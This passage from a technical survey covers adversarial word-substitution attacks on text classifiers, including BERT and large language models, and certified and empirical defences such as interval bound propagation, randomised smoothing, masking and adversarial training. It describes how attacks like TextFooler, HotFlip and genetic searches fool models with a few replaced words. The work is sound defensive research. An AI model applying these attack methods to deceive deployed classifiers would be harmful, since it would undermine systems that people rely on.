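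Of the three designs tested on IMDB, the CNN had the highest certified accuracy, at 74.2%. The table gives results for the other networks. For SNLI, the attacker could change only the second sentence of each pair.

| Task and network | Normal training: certified | Normal training: under attack | IBP training: certified | IBP training: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, averaged word vectors | 0.8% | 9.6% | 68.9% | 70.5% |
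| IMDB, LSTM | 0.0% | 6.9% | 63.0% | 64.7% |
| SNLI, summed word vectors | 2.3% | 40.5% | 72.7% | 75.0% |
| SNLI, attention between the sentences | 1.4% | 40.3% | 72.4% | 73.7% |

The true robust accuracy of every IBP-trained network lies within a range of at most 2.3 points, compared with almost 40 points for the normally trained SNLI networks. The LSTM did worst on IMDB, and Jia and colleagues suggest that its bounds loosen over the many steps from the first word to the last.

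IBP training reduced accuracy on unchanged texts from 89% to 81% for the IMDB CNN, and from 83% to 79% for the SNLI network with summed vectors. The CNN reached only 86% on the reviews it had trained on, so overfitting didn't explain the drop. A larger network didn't help. Each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as normal, but certifying 1,000 reviews took only 5 seconds, compared with over three hours for the genetic attack on the same reviews.

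IBP training most reduced the errors that required many replacements. The genetic attack on the IBP-trained CNN usually either succeeded by changing a couple of words or failed. Adding reviews with random word replacements to the training data did not have this effect, because these reviews cover few of the possible combinations.

### Limiting the number of replaced words

The box around every word's alternatives lets all the words change at once. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) use a tighter region when at most k words can change. They list every text with exactly one replacement and write d for the difference between its vectors and those of the original text x. The tighter region is the simplex spanned by x and all the points x + k × d.

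This region contains every text with k replacements at different positions. Such a text is x + d₁ + … + dₖ, which is the average of the k points x + k × d₁, …, x + k × dₖ. Texts with fewer replacements also lie inside, because the average can include x in place of each missing point.

Huang and colleagues run each corner of the simplex through the first layer, record the lowest and highest value of each unit, and continue with ordinary IBP. The first layer's bounds are therefore computed without impossible mixtures of coordinates within one word. Later layers still use boxes and lose information as before.

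Suppose the best replacement for each word in a 20-word text raises a first-layer input by 0.1. The full box allows a rise of 2.0, but the simplex for k = 2 allows only 0.2. The simplex is less useful when the effects are uneven. If three words have effects of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 and the others have none, the simplex allows 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, more than the 0.8 allowed by the full box. The exact limit for this input is 0.7, the sum of the two largest effects.

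They tested small CNNs on SST, the source of the short film reviews in SST-2. They took synonyms from a paraphrase database and kept only those with the same part of speech as the original word. The substitution sets were small enough that they could also check every combination of up to three replacements, so the last column gives the true robust accuracy.

| Training | Unchanged texts | Under attack | Every combination checked |
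|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| Random changed texts added | 85.4% | 72.7% | 71.6% |
| Attacked texts added | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| IBP | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

IBP training raised true robust accuracy by 6.7 points over normal training but lowered accuracy on unchanged texts by 3.1 points. The HotFlip attack, which uses gradients to choose replacements, missed some damaging combinations for every network. The gap between accuracy under attack and true robust accuracy was much larger for typing errors, where many more changes are possible. With up to three wrong characters, a network trained on attacked texts scored 74.9% under attack but only 25.8% when Huang and colleagues checked every combination. The IBP-trained network scored 73.1% on both measures.

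These robust accuracies come from exhaustive checks, not from IBP certificates. IBP certified few texts for networks trained without it, partly because the vectors of synonyms can be far apart. Counter-fitted vectors increased the number of texts that IBP could certify by up to 33.2%.

### Sharing work between combinations

A certificate for a recurrent network can take the edit budget into account at every word. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) introduces a language for describing allowed edits, including substitutions, insertions, deletions and swaps. Its training method searches for damaging edits of some kinds and calculates bounds on the effects of the others. ARC, a 2021 method by the same researchers, certifies LSTMs against combinations of such edits by sharing calculations between edited texts.

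For substitutions, the idea is to keep a box B(i, j) that contains every state the LSTM can reach after reading i words, j of them replaced. There are two ways to reach such a state:

- start from B(i − 1, j) and read the original word i;
- start from B(i − 1, j − 1) and read one of its alternatives.

The new box has to contain the results of both. After the last word, the boxes for j = 0 to k cover every allowed text.

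With 20 words, 8 alternatives per word and k = 4, each position needs at most 5 LSTM steps for the original word and 32 for the alternatives. The total is at most 740 steps, whereas checking every combination would mean running the LSTM on about 20 million complete texts. The resulting limit is looser because states from different texts share a box, and later steps must also cover mixtures of those states. As the budget grows, more texts share the boxes, so the certificate tends to become weaker.

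### The safe radius of a text

A certificate for a substitution set covers only the listed words. In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) instead study the maximal safe radius, the largest distance such that the vectors of chosen words can move anywhere within it without changing the label. Any word whose vector lies within that distance of the original is a safe replacement, whether or not it appears in a list of synonyms.

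The exact radius is NP-hard to compute, so the method computes a lower and an upper bound instead. The lower bound comes from tools that bound each activation function between straight lines. The upper bound comes from a search for replacements that change the label, since the radius can't exceed the distance to such a text. The search builds a tree that changes one word at the first level and two at the second, and it concentrates on branches where the network's confidence drops most.

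For networks with small word vectors, the lower limit for a single word in some IMDB reviews exceeded the largest distance between any two vectors, so replacing that word with any other word in the vocabulary could not change the label. But small vectors can reduce accuracy. On AG-News, a network with 5 numbers per word was right 41.4% of the time, compared with 89.2% for one using GloVe vectors with 50 numbers per word.

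The certified distance per word fell when several words moved at once. The table gives averages for the GloVe network on AG-News, with each coordinate scaled to a range of 1.

| Words that may move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified distance in each coordinate | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.008 |

The number of words times the distance stays close to 0.04. Additive effects would produce this pattern if the words had similar influence, because two words each moving half as far would have the same total effect as one word moving the full distance. The pattern does not show that the real effects are additive, since the table contains only lower bounds on the true radii.

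The limits can also be very far apart. For single-word changes on SST with the same GloVe vectors, the average lower limit was 0.7% of the largest possible distance and the average upper limit was 64.6%. The search found a damaging replacement of one word for 81.1% of these texts, and of up to four words for 97.6%. But the search only had to preserve grammar, and one of its successes replaced "horrible" with "gratifying" and "horribly" with "decently", which should change a correct classifier's answer.

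### Checking every combination

*TextVerifier* (Sun and Ruan, 2023) measures the radius as a number of words, which is closer to a budget. It finds the smallest number of replacements that changes the label by trying all replacements of one word, then of two, then of three. If no combination of p words changes the label, at least p + 1 replacements are needed.

Between these complete checks, a quicker search gives an upper limit. It combines the most damaging replacements until the label changes, then restores any original words it can without changing the label back. The user can stop at any time and still have valid upper and lower limits. For one Yelp review and a CNN, the limits were 1 and 9 after the first round and met at 3 after the third.

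The method treats the network as a black box, so it works on BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters, as well as on a small CNN. The amount of computation depends on the number of combinations. With 30 replaceable words and 20 alternatives each, there are 600 single replacements, 174,000 pairs and 32 million triples. Sun and Ruan therefore cut texts to 50 or 100 words and used 20 or 50 alternatives per word, depending on the dataset.

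In a test with BERT, the limits met by the second round for more than 850 of about 900 correctly classified texts. The limits meet when the check finds a damaging combination, so one or two replacements were enough to fool BERT on over nine in ten of these texts. The long lists of alternatives probably explain much of this, since BERT did much better in the exhaustive check by Yang and colleagues, who allowed only five candidates per word.

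Exhaustive checking is the simplest exact method when the substitution lists are short. In Huang and colleagues' SST experiment, a sentence had at most 49 versions with one replacement, 674 with up to two and 5,136 with up to three. Checking every version became infeasible at six replacements. IBP needs the equivalent of two runs of the model, however many replacements are allowed, but it may fail to certify a safe text.

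A mathematical solver can sometimes find the exact answer without trying every text. Tomonari, Nishino and Yamamoto (2022), in *Robustness Evaluation of Text Classification Models Using Mathematical Optimization*, give each possible replacement a variable that is 1 if the attacker makes it and 0 otherwise. Each ReLU gets a similar variable that records whether its input is positive. Once these variables are fixed, every value in the network follows from linear equations, so a solver can find the smallest number of replacements that changes the label. It can also discard groups of combinations when a bound shows that none of them can improve on the best solution so far.

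The network had only two numbers per word vector and one hidden layer of 64 units, and the solver took a few seconds per text. Among texts whose label could change, the smallest damaging combination averaged 1.99 words for SST-2 and 4.81 for IMDB. The solver and TextFooler both left the network with 28.0% accuracy on SST-2 and 0% on IMDB. TextFooler found a damaging combination wherever one existed, but often changed more words than necessary.

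### Transformers

In a transformer's attention layers, each position depends on all the others, and the values multiplied together both depend on the input words. Plain IBP gives loose bounds there because it does not track these shared dependencies. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verification method for transformers. The method, called linear relaxation, bounds each value by a linear function of earlier values instead of by a constant, which gives much tighter bounds than IBP.

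For a product of u and v, the method uses the lower limit of u, written u_L, and the upper limit of v, written v_U. Since (u − u_L)(v_U − v) can't be negative, multiplying out gives

uv ≤ v_U × u + u_L × v − u_L × v_U.

If u and v both lie between 0 and 1, this becomes uv ≤ u. If the network next calculates uv − u, IBP gives an upper bound of 1 because it treats uv and u as unrelated. The linear bound gives 0, which is the true maximum.

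A second linear limit gives uv ≤ v, which is better if the network next calculates uv − v. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) use a weighted average of the two limits. Every such average is a valid limit, so their program can adjust the weights to raise the lower limit on the margin, much as training adjusts a network. Shi and colleagues effectively give the first limit all the weight.

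The tests covered transformers with up to six layers and TinyBERT, a compact four-layer relative of BERT. In most cases, the new method certified larger changes to a word's vector, up to 3.6 times as large with six layers. The advantage grew with depth because each additional layer gave the program more limits to improve.

The method can handle any chosen set of words, but each of the 1,400 tests moved only one word's vector. The tests measured how far that vector could move, not whether the network was robust to a list of synonyms. The results therefore provide no certified accuracy for joint substitutions.

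DeepT, a transformer verifier from 2021, represents each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. Shared parts cancel when the network subtracts one value from another. According to *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022), this line of work also reduces the number of unknowns to save time and uses the fact that attention weights sum to one. This constraint rules out the total of 1.46 in the earlier example.

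### Recurrent networks and the scale of current certificates

Tighter calculations are not the only way to improve certificates, since some networks suit boxes better than others. In Mamba, a recent recurrent design, each memory value follows the rule

new memory = a × old memory + u,

where a lies between 0 and 1, and a and u depend on the layer's input but not on the memory. Xie and Alanwar prove that, once the limits on a and u are known, the best possible boxes lose no further precision as the layer reads more words. The same holds for minGRU, a simplified recurrent network. An LSTM's gates also depend on its previous output, so its box can grow even while the effect of a changed word fades.

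In normally trained LSTMs and GRUs, another gated recurrent design, IBP could certify only tiny changes to a word 16 steps before the end, and none at 128 steps. CROWN, a linear relaxation method, still worked at 64 steps, where IBP failed, but took about 160 to 180 seconds per calculation.

Xie and Alanwar then used IBP to train small networks on IMDB, allowing every word to be replaced by any of up to 8 counter-fitted neighbours. A two-layer minGRU network reached 83.7% accuracy on unchanged reviews and about 75% certified accuracy. Both figures are close to those of Jia and colleagues' CNN, and the certified accuracy is about 12 points higher than their LSTM's, although the reviews and training differed. The minGRU's certified accuracy was still 72.2% when the certificate also had to cover adding any number of copies of a neutral passage before the review and replacing words in those copies.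 Without certified training, no network had any certified reviews, and attacks showed only that true robust accuracy was at most about 50%.

A tighter relaxation did not always certify more reviews. For several IBP-trained networks, CROWN-IBP, which combines linear bounds with interval bounds, certified 9% to 48% of reviews, while plain IBP certified 38.5% to 59%. The interval bounds CROWN-IBP used inside the network were looser than those from the specialised IBP calculation.

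In these studies, certificates that let every word change cover only small networks, with two recurrent layers or a few convolutional and fully connected ones. The largest network checked exhaustively for joint substitutions is BERT-base, on which Yang and colleagues tried every combination of up to four replacements in short texts. An exhaustive check needs only the model's output labels, so it would also work for a current large language model if its answers do not vary between runs, the text is short, and only a few replacements are allowed.

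## Certifying with random substitution and masking

Unlike interval bounds, randomised smoothing can certify a network of any size, because it replaces the network's single prediction with a vote. It makes many randomly altered copies of a text, has the network label each copy, and returns the most common label. The network is called the base classifier, and the whole voting procedure is called the smoothed classifier.

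### Why a few words can move the vote only so far

Write p(c, x) for the vote share of class c, which is the probability that the base classifier assigns c to a random copy of x. Suppose an attacker turns x into x′ by a joint substitution, and that the random alteration produces the same copy from both texts with probability 1 − Δ. The base classifier gives identical copies identical labels, so only the remaining Δ of the vote can differ:

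p(c, x) − Δ ≤ p(c, x′) ≤ p(c, x) + Δ.

In the worst case, the correct class's vote share falls by Δ and another class's rises by Δ. The label therefore cannot change if the correct class leads every other class by more than 2Δ. With two classes, this means a vote share above 0.5 + Δ.

This argument holds for any base classifier. It also needs no separate calculation for interactions between replacements, because it allows for a label change in every copy in the remaining Δ.

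### SAFER

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) creates the copies by replacing words at random. Each word w has a perturbation set P(w), normally of 100 words, and its replacement in each copy is drawn independently and uniformly from that set. P(w) is not the same as the attacker's substitution set S(w).

The certificate depends on how much the perturbation sets of a word and its substitutes have in common. The overlap of w is the smallest value of

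|P(w) ∩ P(w′)| / |P(w)|

over all substitutes w′ in S(w). The limit on the vote follows in three steps:

1. A copy of x could also have come from x′ if, at every changed position, the word drawn belongs to both perturbation sets. At the unchanged positions the sets are identical.
2. The draws are independent, so the probability of such a copy is at least the product of the overlaps at the changed positions.
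3. The attacker does best by changing the k words with the smallest overlaps o₁, …, oₖ. Therefore Δ = 1 − o₁ × … × oₖ.

If every word shares 98 of its 100 perturbation words with its worst substitute, five replacements give Δ = 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096, and the correct class must lead by more than 0.19. With twenty replacements, the required lead rises to 0.66. Beyond 34 replacements, 2Δ exceeds 1, so even a unanimous vote is not enough to certify the prediction.

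The proof assumes that the perturbation sets of a word and its substitutes have the same size. If instead P(w) has two members and P(w′) has those two plus two more, the overlap is 2/2 = 1, so the formula gives Δ = 0. But half of the draws from P(w′) are words not in P(w), so the vote could change by 0.5.

Ye and colleagues build their perturbation sets to meet this condition. They link synonyms in chains, as Jia and colleagues did, which divides the vocabulary into groups. In a group of 100 words or more, each word's perturbation set is its 100 nearest members. In a smaller group, every word gets the whole group, so the overlap is 1 and replacing the word can't affect the vote. SAFER can therefore certify long reviews in which every word may change, even though 100 words with an overlap of 0.98 each would give Δ = 0.87.

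They also prove that the limit is the best possible given only the vote shares, because for any pair of leading shares, some base classifier has exactly those shares and loses the full Δ.

On IMDB, with every word replaceable, SAFER certified 81.2% of reviews for a CNN, while IBP certified 79.7% with the training method of Jia and colleagues. The test had 1,250 reviews, so a gap this small could be due to chance. SAFER made a larger gain with BERT, certifying 87.4% of reviews, whereas IBP could not be applied to BERT. On Amazon reviews with five classes, SAFER certified only 24.9% and IBP certified 14.0%.

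The size of the perturbation sets involves a trade-off, as these results for the IMDB CNN show.

| Size of perturbation set | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unchanged texts | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.1% | 84.8% | 67.5% |
| Certified accuracy | 65.6% | 77.3% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 65.1% |

Larger sets overlap more, so almost every correct answer is certified. But the copies drift further from the original meaning, and fewer answers are correct.

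### Sampling error

A 20-word text with 100 candidates per position has 10⁴⁰ possible copies, so no one can calculate the exact vote. Ye and colleagues draw n = 5,000 copies and subtract an allowance for sampling error. For C classes and an error probability of δ, Hoeffding's inequality puts the allowance for the lead at

2 × √((log(1/δ) + log C) / (2n)).

With two classes and δ = 1%, the allowance is 0.046, so the observed lead must exceed 2Δ + 0.046. Halving the allowance requires four times as many copies.

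For each text that fails the condition, the procedure has at most a 1% chance of certifying it anyway. Among 1,000 texts that narrowly fail, about ten could therefore receive a false certificate.

Sampling also affects the classifier's answers. The certificate covers the exact vote, but in practice the classifier estimates that vote from a limited number of copies. If an attack reduces the correct class to 50.5% of the exact vote, the exact vote still gives the right label, but a vote over 1,000 copies would be wrong more than a third of the time.

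### Masking

SAFER's guarantee holds only for attackers who keep to the listed substitutes. Bouri and Saoud object that most certified defences assume attackers will do this, though real attackers need not. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, avoid this assumption with a method called RanMASK. Each copy of the text keeps v randomly chosen words and replaces the rest with a mask marker. The base classifier trains on texts masked in the same way.

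If all k changed words are hidden, the copies of x and x′ are identical, whatever the new words are. A text of W words has C(W, v) ways to choose the visible words, and C(W − k, v) of them avoid the changed positions. Therefore

Δ = 1 − C(W − k, v) / C(W, v).

Take a 100-word text with 10 visible words and five changed ones. The probability that all five are hidden is

(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.584.

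The vote can then shift by at most 0.416, and the simplest certificate needs a correct-class vote above 0.916. With 5,000 copies, the observed share must be about 0.923 to allow for sampling error at 95% confidence.

The table gives the vote share needed for a 100-word text. A dash means that even a unanimous vote would not be enough.

| Words changed | 30 visible | 10 visible | 5 visible |
|---|---|---|---|
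| 1 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.550 |
| 2 | – | 0.691 | 0.598 |
| 3 | – | 0.773 | 0.644 |
| 5 | – | 0.916 | 0.730 |
| 6 | – | 0.978 | 0.771 |
| 10 | – | – | 0.916 |
| 12 | – | – | 0.980 |

Masking more words allows a larger budget but leaves the base classifier fewer words to label the text from. In a review whose only positive word is "love", a masking rate of 90% hides that word in nine copies out of ten. On SST-2, a dataset of short film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4% at a masking rate of 30% to 81.4% at 80% and 49.6% at 90%, which is no better than guessing. Masking harms news topic classification less because many words in an article point to its topic.

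Masking should work especially well against damage that depends on an interaction between replacements. If a label changes only when two particular replacements appear together, both are visible in just 0.9% of copies that show 10 of 100 words. The certificate must still allow for a shift of 0.191, the probability that at least one of the two is visible, because a single replacement might change the label of a copy in which most of the context is missing.

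### RanMASK's published figures

Zeng and colleagues use a less demanding condition than the one above:

p − βΔ > 0.5,

where p is the correct class's vote share and β is the share of correct labels among copies that show at least one changed word. Setting β = 1 gives the simplest certificate. They estimated β for randomly chosen positions, found that it was close to p, and used p in its place.

Setting β = p can produce a false certificate because an attacker doesn't choose positions at random. Suppose p is 0.87 in the example with five changed words. The condition with β = p gives 0.87 × 0.584 = 0.508, so the text passes. But the five words may be the ones that carry the sentiment, and the base classifier may be right on every copy that shows any of them. β is then 1, and replacing the five words could reduce the vote share to 0.87 − 0.416 = 0.454.

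The published medians also appear to be one word too high. The left side of the condition equals the share of copies that hide every changed word and have the correct label. For one changed word, this share can't exceed the masking rate, so no text can meet the condition at a rate of 20%, 30% or 40%. Zeng and colleagues nevertheless report a median of one certified word at each of these rates on SST-2. Their published procedure raises k until the condition fails, then returns that k instead of the previous value.

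The table shows their results for AG-News, with one word subtracted from each median.

| Masking rate | Accuracy on unchanged texts | Median certified words, as reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 4 |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 | 4 |

The correction lowers the best median on SST-2 from two words to one. The corrected figures still rely on β = p, so the worst-case medians may be lower. *MaskPure* (2024) adopts the same estimate of β and reports one certified word at a masking rate of only 10%, which is impossible for the same reason.

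RanMASK also helped against an actual attack, TextFooler. On AG-News, accuracy under attack rose from 15.8% for ordinary RoBERTa to 55.1% with 90% masking. When Zeng and colleagues averaged the base classifier's scores instead of counting votes, accuracy was 42.7%. They note that counting votes can misdirect attacks that search greedily using the classifier's scores, so part of the improvement may come from a weaker search.

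### Deleting words

Masking protects against replacements but not against a single inserted word, which changes the length of the text. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, delete words instead, each with probability q. If the attacker replaces k words, all of them disappear with probability q^k, and the copies of x and x′ are then identical. So Δ = 1 − q^k, and the certified budget is the largest k for which

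q^k ≥ 1 − lead/2.

With q = 0.9 and k = 5, Δ is 0.410, almost the same as for masking. The same budget also covers insertions and deletions.

The comparison of the two methods used RoBERTa as the base classifier, with 4,000 copies per certificate at 95% confidence. LUN and SatNews are datasets for detecting unreliable news.

| Task | Average words | Rate | Accuracy, deletion | Accuracy, masking | Median certified words, deletion | Median certified words, masking |
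|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 80% | 93.3% | 93.9% | 2 | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 88.3% | 86.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Spam e-mails | 228 | 90% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 90% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 95% | 92.1% | 90.1% | 8 | 7 |

The two-word median for masking on AG-News at an 80% rate agrees with the corrected RanMASK figure. The e-mails and IMDB reviews have nearly the same length and the same deletion rate, but very different budgets. A 90% deletion rate can certify at most six words, so the vote on at least half of the e-mails must have been close to unanimous. Sentiment often depends on a few words, and the votes on film reviews are more divided.

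*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) sets the deletion rate according to the text's length, because long texts can lose a larger share of their words and still be recognisable. Most of the new theory deals with insertions and deletions, which change the length and therefore the rate. A joint substitution changes neither, so the formula above still applies, with the rate for that length.

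They report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That increase corresponds to only roughly five more certified words, because in the CERT-ED results each additional certified word multiplies the number of covered texts by about a million or more.

### WordDP

Differential privacy is a standard for releasing statistics from a database so that changing one record hardly affects the results. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) treats a text as the database and its words as the records. Its method, WordDP, is meant to ensure that replacing up to L words multiplies or divides the expected score of any class by at most e^ε.

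The score of the correct class can then fall to its original value divided by e^ε, and a rival's can rise to e^ε times its original value. The label is safe if

correct score > e^(2ε) × highest rival score.

With two classes, the correct class needs a score above 0.73 for ε = 0.5, 0.88 for ε = 1 and 0.95 for ε = 1.5. On IMDB, certified accuracy approached zero at about ε = 1.5.

To produce the scores, WordDP draws random texts within L replacements of the input and gives more weight to those that the network scores similarly to the input. Wang and colleagues draw the texts uniformly and apply the weights when averaging, which takes one network run per drawn text and one for the input. Drawing texts according to the weights would require running the network on every text within L replacements.

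The privacy argument requires the same list of candidate texts before and after the attack, but a defender who receives x′ can only draw texts around x′. In a 100-word text with L = 5, nearly all the candidates around x differ from it in exactly five places. If the attacker has also replaced five words, a typical candidate differs from x′ in about ten places, so the defender would never draw it. The two lists therefore share few texts, and the limit of e^ε does not follow.

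The lists coincide if every word may change and all the words in a synonym set share that set as their synonyms, which Wang and colleagues assume. But in that case a uniform vote would already have Δ = 0. Real near-synonyms rarely form such sets, because chains of them connect even "good" and "bad".

On AG-News, certified accuracy was usually higher for a larger budget L, although a guarantee for more words should be harder to obtain. Wang and colleagues explain that a larger L makes the copies more random, so the outputs for different texts are harder to tell apart.

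In a further test, Wang and colleagues attacked certified texts with PWWS, within the budget, and counted how many the smoothed classifier still labelled correctly. At its best setting, WordDP got 97.2% right on IMDB but only 71.9% on AG-News, even though it was nearly always right on unchanged texts. These errors give reason to doubt the certificates, which should guarantee that the labels don't change. However, some of PWWS's WordNet replacements may lie outside the substitution sets, which could also explain SAFER's lower figures of 72.7% and 64.7%.

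### Text-CRS

SAFER draws every member of a perturbation set with equal probability. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) favours close synonyms, so "excellent" replaces "good" more often than "admirable" does. It ranks a word's synonyms by similarity and multiplies the probability by e^(−ε) at each step down the ranking, where ε = 5/s and s is the number of synonyms in the set.

The budget is now a total of ranks instead of a number of words. If the correct class has vote share a and its closest rival has b, the certified total is

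R = (1/ε) × the larger of ½ log(a/b) and −log(1 − a + b).

With s = 50 and a vote of 99% to 1%, R is 39. This would cover 39 words replaced by their closest synonym, or any four words replaced by any of their eight closest synonyms, since 4 × 8 = 32. With s = 250 and the same vote, R rises to 195, which would cover 24 words with eight alternatives each.

The formula treats synonyms as points on a line, so replacing a word only shifts the starting point. Real synonym lists don't have this structure, because the second synonym of "excellent" need not be the third synonym of "good". If the lists of two synonyms shared only half of their probability, one replacement could shift the vote by 0.5, while the formula would certify dozens of ranks as safe. SAFER measures the overlap between the lists directly.

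The table compares certified accuracy for BERT on 500 texts per task. The noise levels correspond to s = 50, 100 and 250. CISS combines IBP with smoothing.

| Task | Noise | SAFER | CISS | Text-CRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | low | 92.0% | 85.6% | 92.8% |
| | medium | 89.2% | 86.8% | 92.0% |
| | high | 87.2% | 85.6% | 91.2% |
| IMDB | low | 86.4% | 84.8% | 89.6% |
| | medium | 82.8% | 82.4% | 83.6% |
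| | high | 75.8% | 84.0% | 78.8% |

Zhang, Hong and colleagues write that Text-CRS was more accurate than the other two methods in every setting, but CISS was more accurate on IMDB at high noise.

The table doesn't state a budget, so readers can't tell from it how many replaced words the certificates cover. In plots against R, certified accuracy declines and then drops abruptly to zero. This drop is unavoidable with a finite sample. With 100,000 copies per text and 99.9% confidence, even a unanimous vote proves only that the winning class's true share is at least 99.993%. This limits R to about 89 for s = 50 and 444 for s = 250, or 11 and 55 words with eight alternatives each.

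They also took 500 IMDB reviews that TextFooler had already altered to fool ordinary BERT, and certified 84.4% of them. Bouri and Saoud list the same figure for Text-CRS beside 90.6% for GBM, so they are probably comparing GBM's result under a new attack on GBM with Text-CRS's result on old attacks against a different model.

### Sampling costs and large language models

In principle, smoothing can certify a large language model used as a classifier, because it uses only the labels of the copies. The main obstacle is the number of times the model must be run.

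| Method | Copies for the answer | Copies for the certificate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | not separate | 5,000 | 99% |
| RanMASK | 1,000 | 5,000 | 95% |
| CERT-ED | 1,000 | 4,000 | 95% |
| Text-CRS | 100 | 100,000 | 99.9% |

For a 300-word review, 5,000 copies contain 1.5 million words and 100,000 copies contain 30 million. Deletion takes less compute because, at a rate of 90%, each copy has only about 30 words. Huang, Marchant and colleagues measured a threefold speed-up over masking.

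Wang and colleagues report that certifying an IMDB review with a small LSTM took 6 seconds with WordDP and 230 seconds with SAFER. They attribute the difference to SAFER's calculation of overlaps, but these depend only on the vocabulary, so one could calculate them once and store them.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models because smoothing works with any model. One of its methods masks each token independently with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.9, the chance that five changed tokens are all masked is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, as with deletion. The paper notes that its limit closely resembles SAFER's. It also describes an earlier certificate for language models that deletes tokens to guard against inserted text.

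SAFER, RanMASK and CERT-ED all train their base classifiers on altered copies of texts, but a language model that classifies from an instruction has not been trained on masked texts. Without such training, its votes are likely to be more divided and its certified budgets smaller.

*RobustMask* (2025) extends the masking vote to networks that rank documents for a search query. An attacker changes words in a document to raise its rank, and the vote limits how far changing a few words can raise it.

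### Comparison with interval bounds

IBP needs the network's weights and a rule for bounding each type of layer, whereas smoothing only needs to run the classifier. Smoothing therefore works equally well with BERT, a character-level network or a model behind a web service. To get good results, though, the defender also has to train the base classifier on altered texts, which requires more access than certification does.

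An IBP certificate is a proof with no sampling error, and it can cover every word changing at once. SAFER can also cover this case, but each of its certificates has up to a 1% chance of being false. Masking and deletion cover any replacement word, even a misspelling or an antonym, but typically for only two to eight words. Protecting against antonyms is not always desirable, since they can change the correct label.

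Unlike IBP, which certifies the network itself, smoothing certifies only the vote over randomly altered copies of the text. A user who runs the base classifier once to save time therefore gets none of the certified protection. In the experiments of Ye and colleagues, ordinary BERT correctly classified 91% of unchanged IMDB reviews but 20.1% of reviews attacked with TextFooler, while the smoothed version had a certified accuracy of 87.4%.

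## Training for joint replacements and checking the result

Certificates restrict the defender to a small network, a short search or a vote over thousands of altered copies of the text. A defender who doesn't need a guarantee can instead train any network on damaging combinations of word replacements, then attack it to see whether the training worked.

### Adding changed texts to the training data

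The simplest method is to attack a trained network, add the texts that fool it to the training data with their original labels, and retrain. This helped in Huang and colleagues' SST experiment, but Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, found no significant gain for BERT on MR. After they added 7,382 texts made by TextFooler to the 9,595 training texts, new attacks succeeded about as often as before.

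Each text added to the training data contains only one of an enormous number of possible combinations of word replacements. That combination fooled the old network, but the retrained network may fail on others.

Training on new random combinations of substitutions at every step takes much less computation than generating attacks. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) uses gradients to find the most important 40% of a text's words and replaces them all with random neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding space. With this training, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG-News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on short Yelp reviews, while accuracy on unchanged texts barely changed.

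Training on random combinations of synonyms works much less well against a stronger search. Random sampling seldom produces the damaging combinations, in training as in testing. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, trained an LSTM on IMDB reviews in which each word was replaced by a random synonym, and averaged its predictions over such copies when testing. Its accuracy was 37.7% under PWWS but only 8.1% under a stronger genetic attack.

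### Searching inside the convex hull

Running a full attack for every training text would take far too long, so Dong and colleagues replace the search over words with a search over vectors. Their method, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), lets each word's vector move anywhere in the convex hull of the vectors of its alternatives, so gradients can guide the search.

Let sᵢⱼ be the j-th option at position i, counting the original word, and let v(sᵢⱼ) be its vector. The changed vector is a weighted average of the options:

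v̂ᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ v(sᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = 1.

To satisfy both conditions automatically, ASCC computes the weights from unrestricted numbers aᵢⱼ by the softmax formula, wᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(aᵢₗ). The inner problem is then to choose all the aᵢⱼ together so as to

maximise β × KL(p(x), p(x̂)) − (α/W) × Σᵢ H(wᵢ), where H(wᵢ) = −Σⱼ wᵢⱼ log wᵢⱼ.

KL measures how far the class probabilities for the changed text x̂ are from those for the original text x. H is the entropy of a word's weights, which is zero when one option has all the weight and largest when the options share it equally. The search takes ten gradient steps. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the ordinary loss on x plus the KL term.

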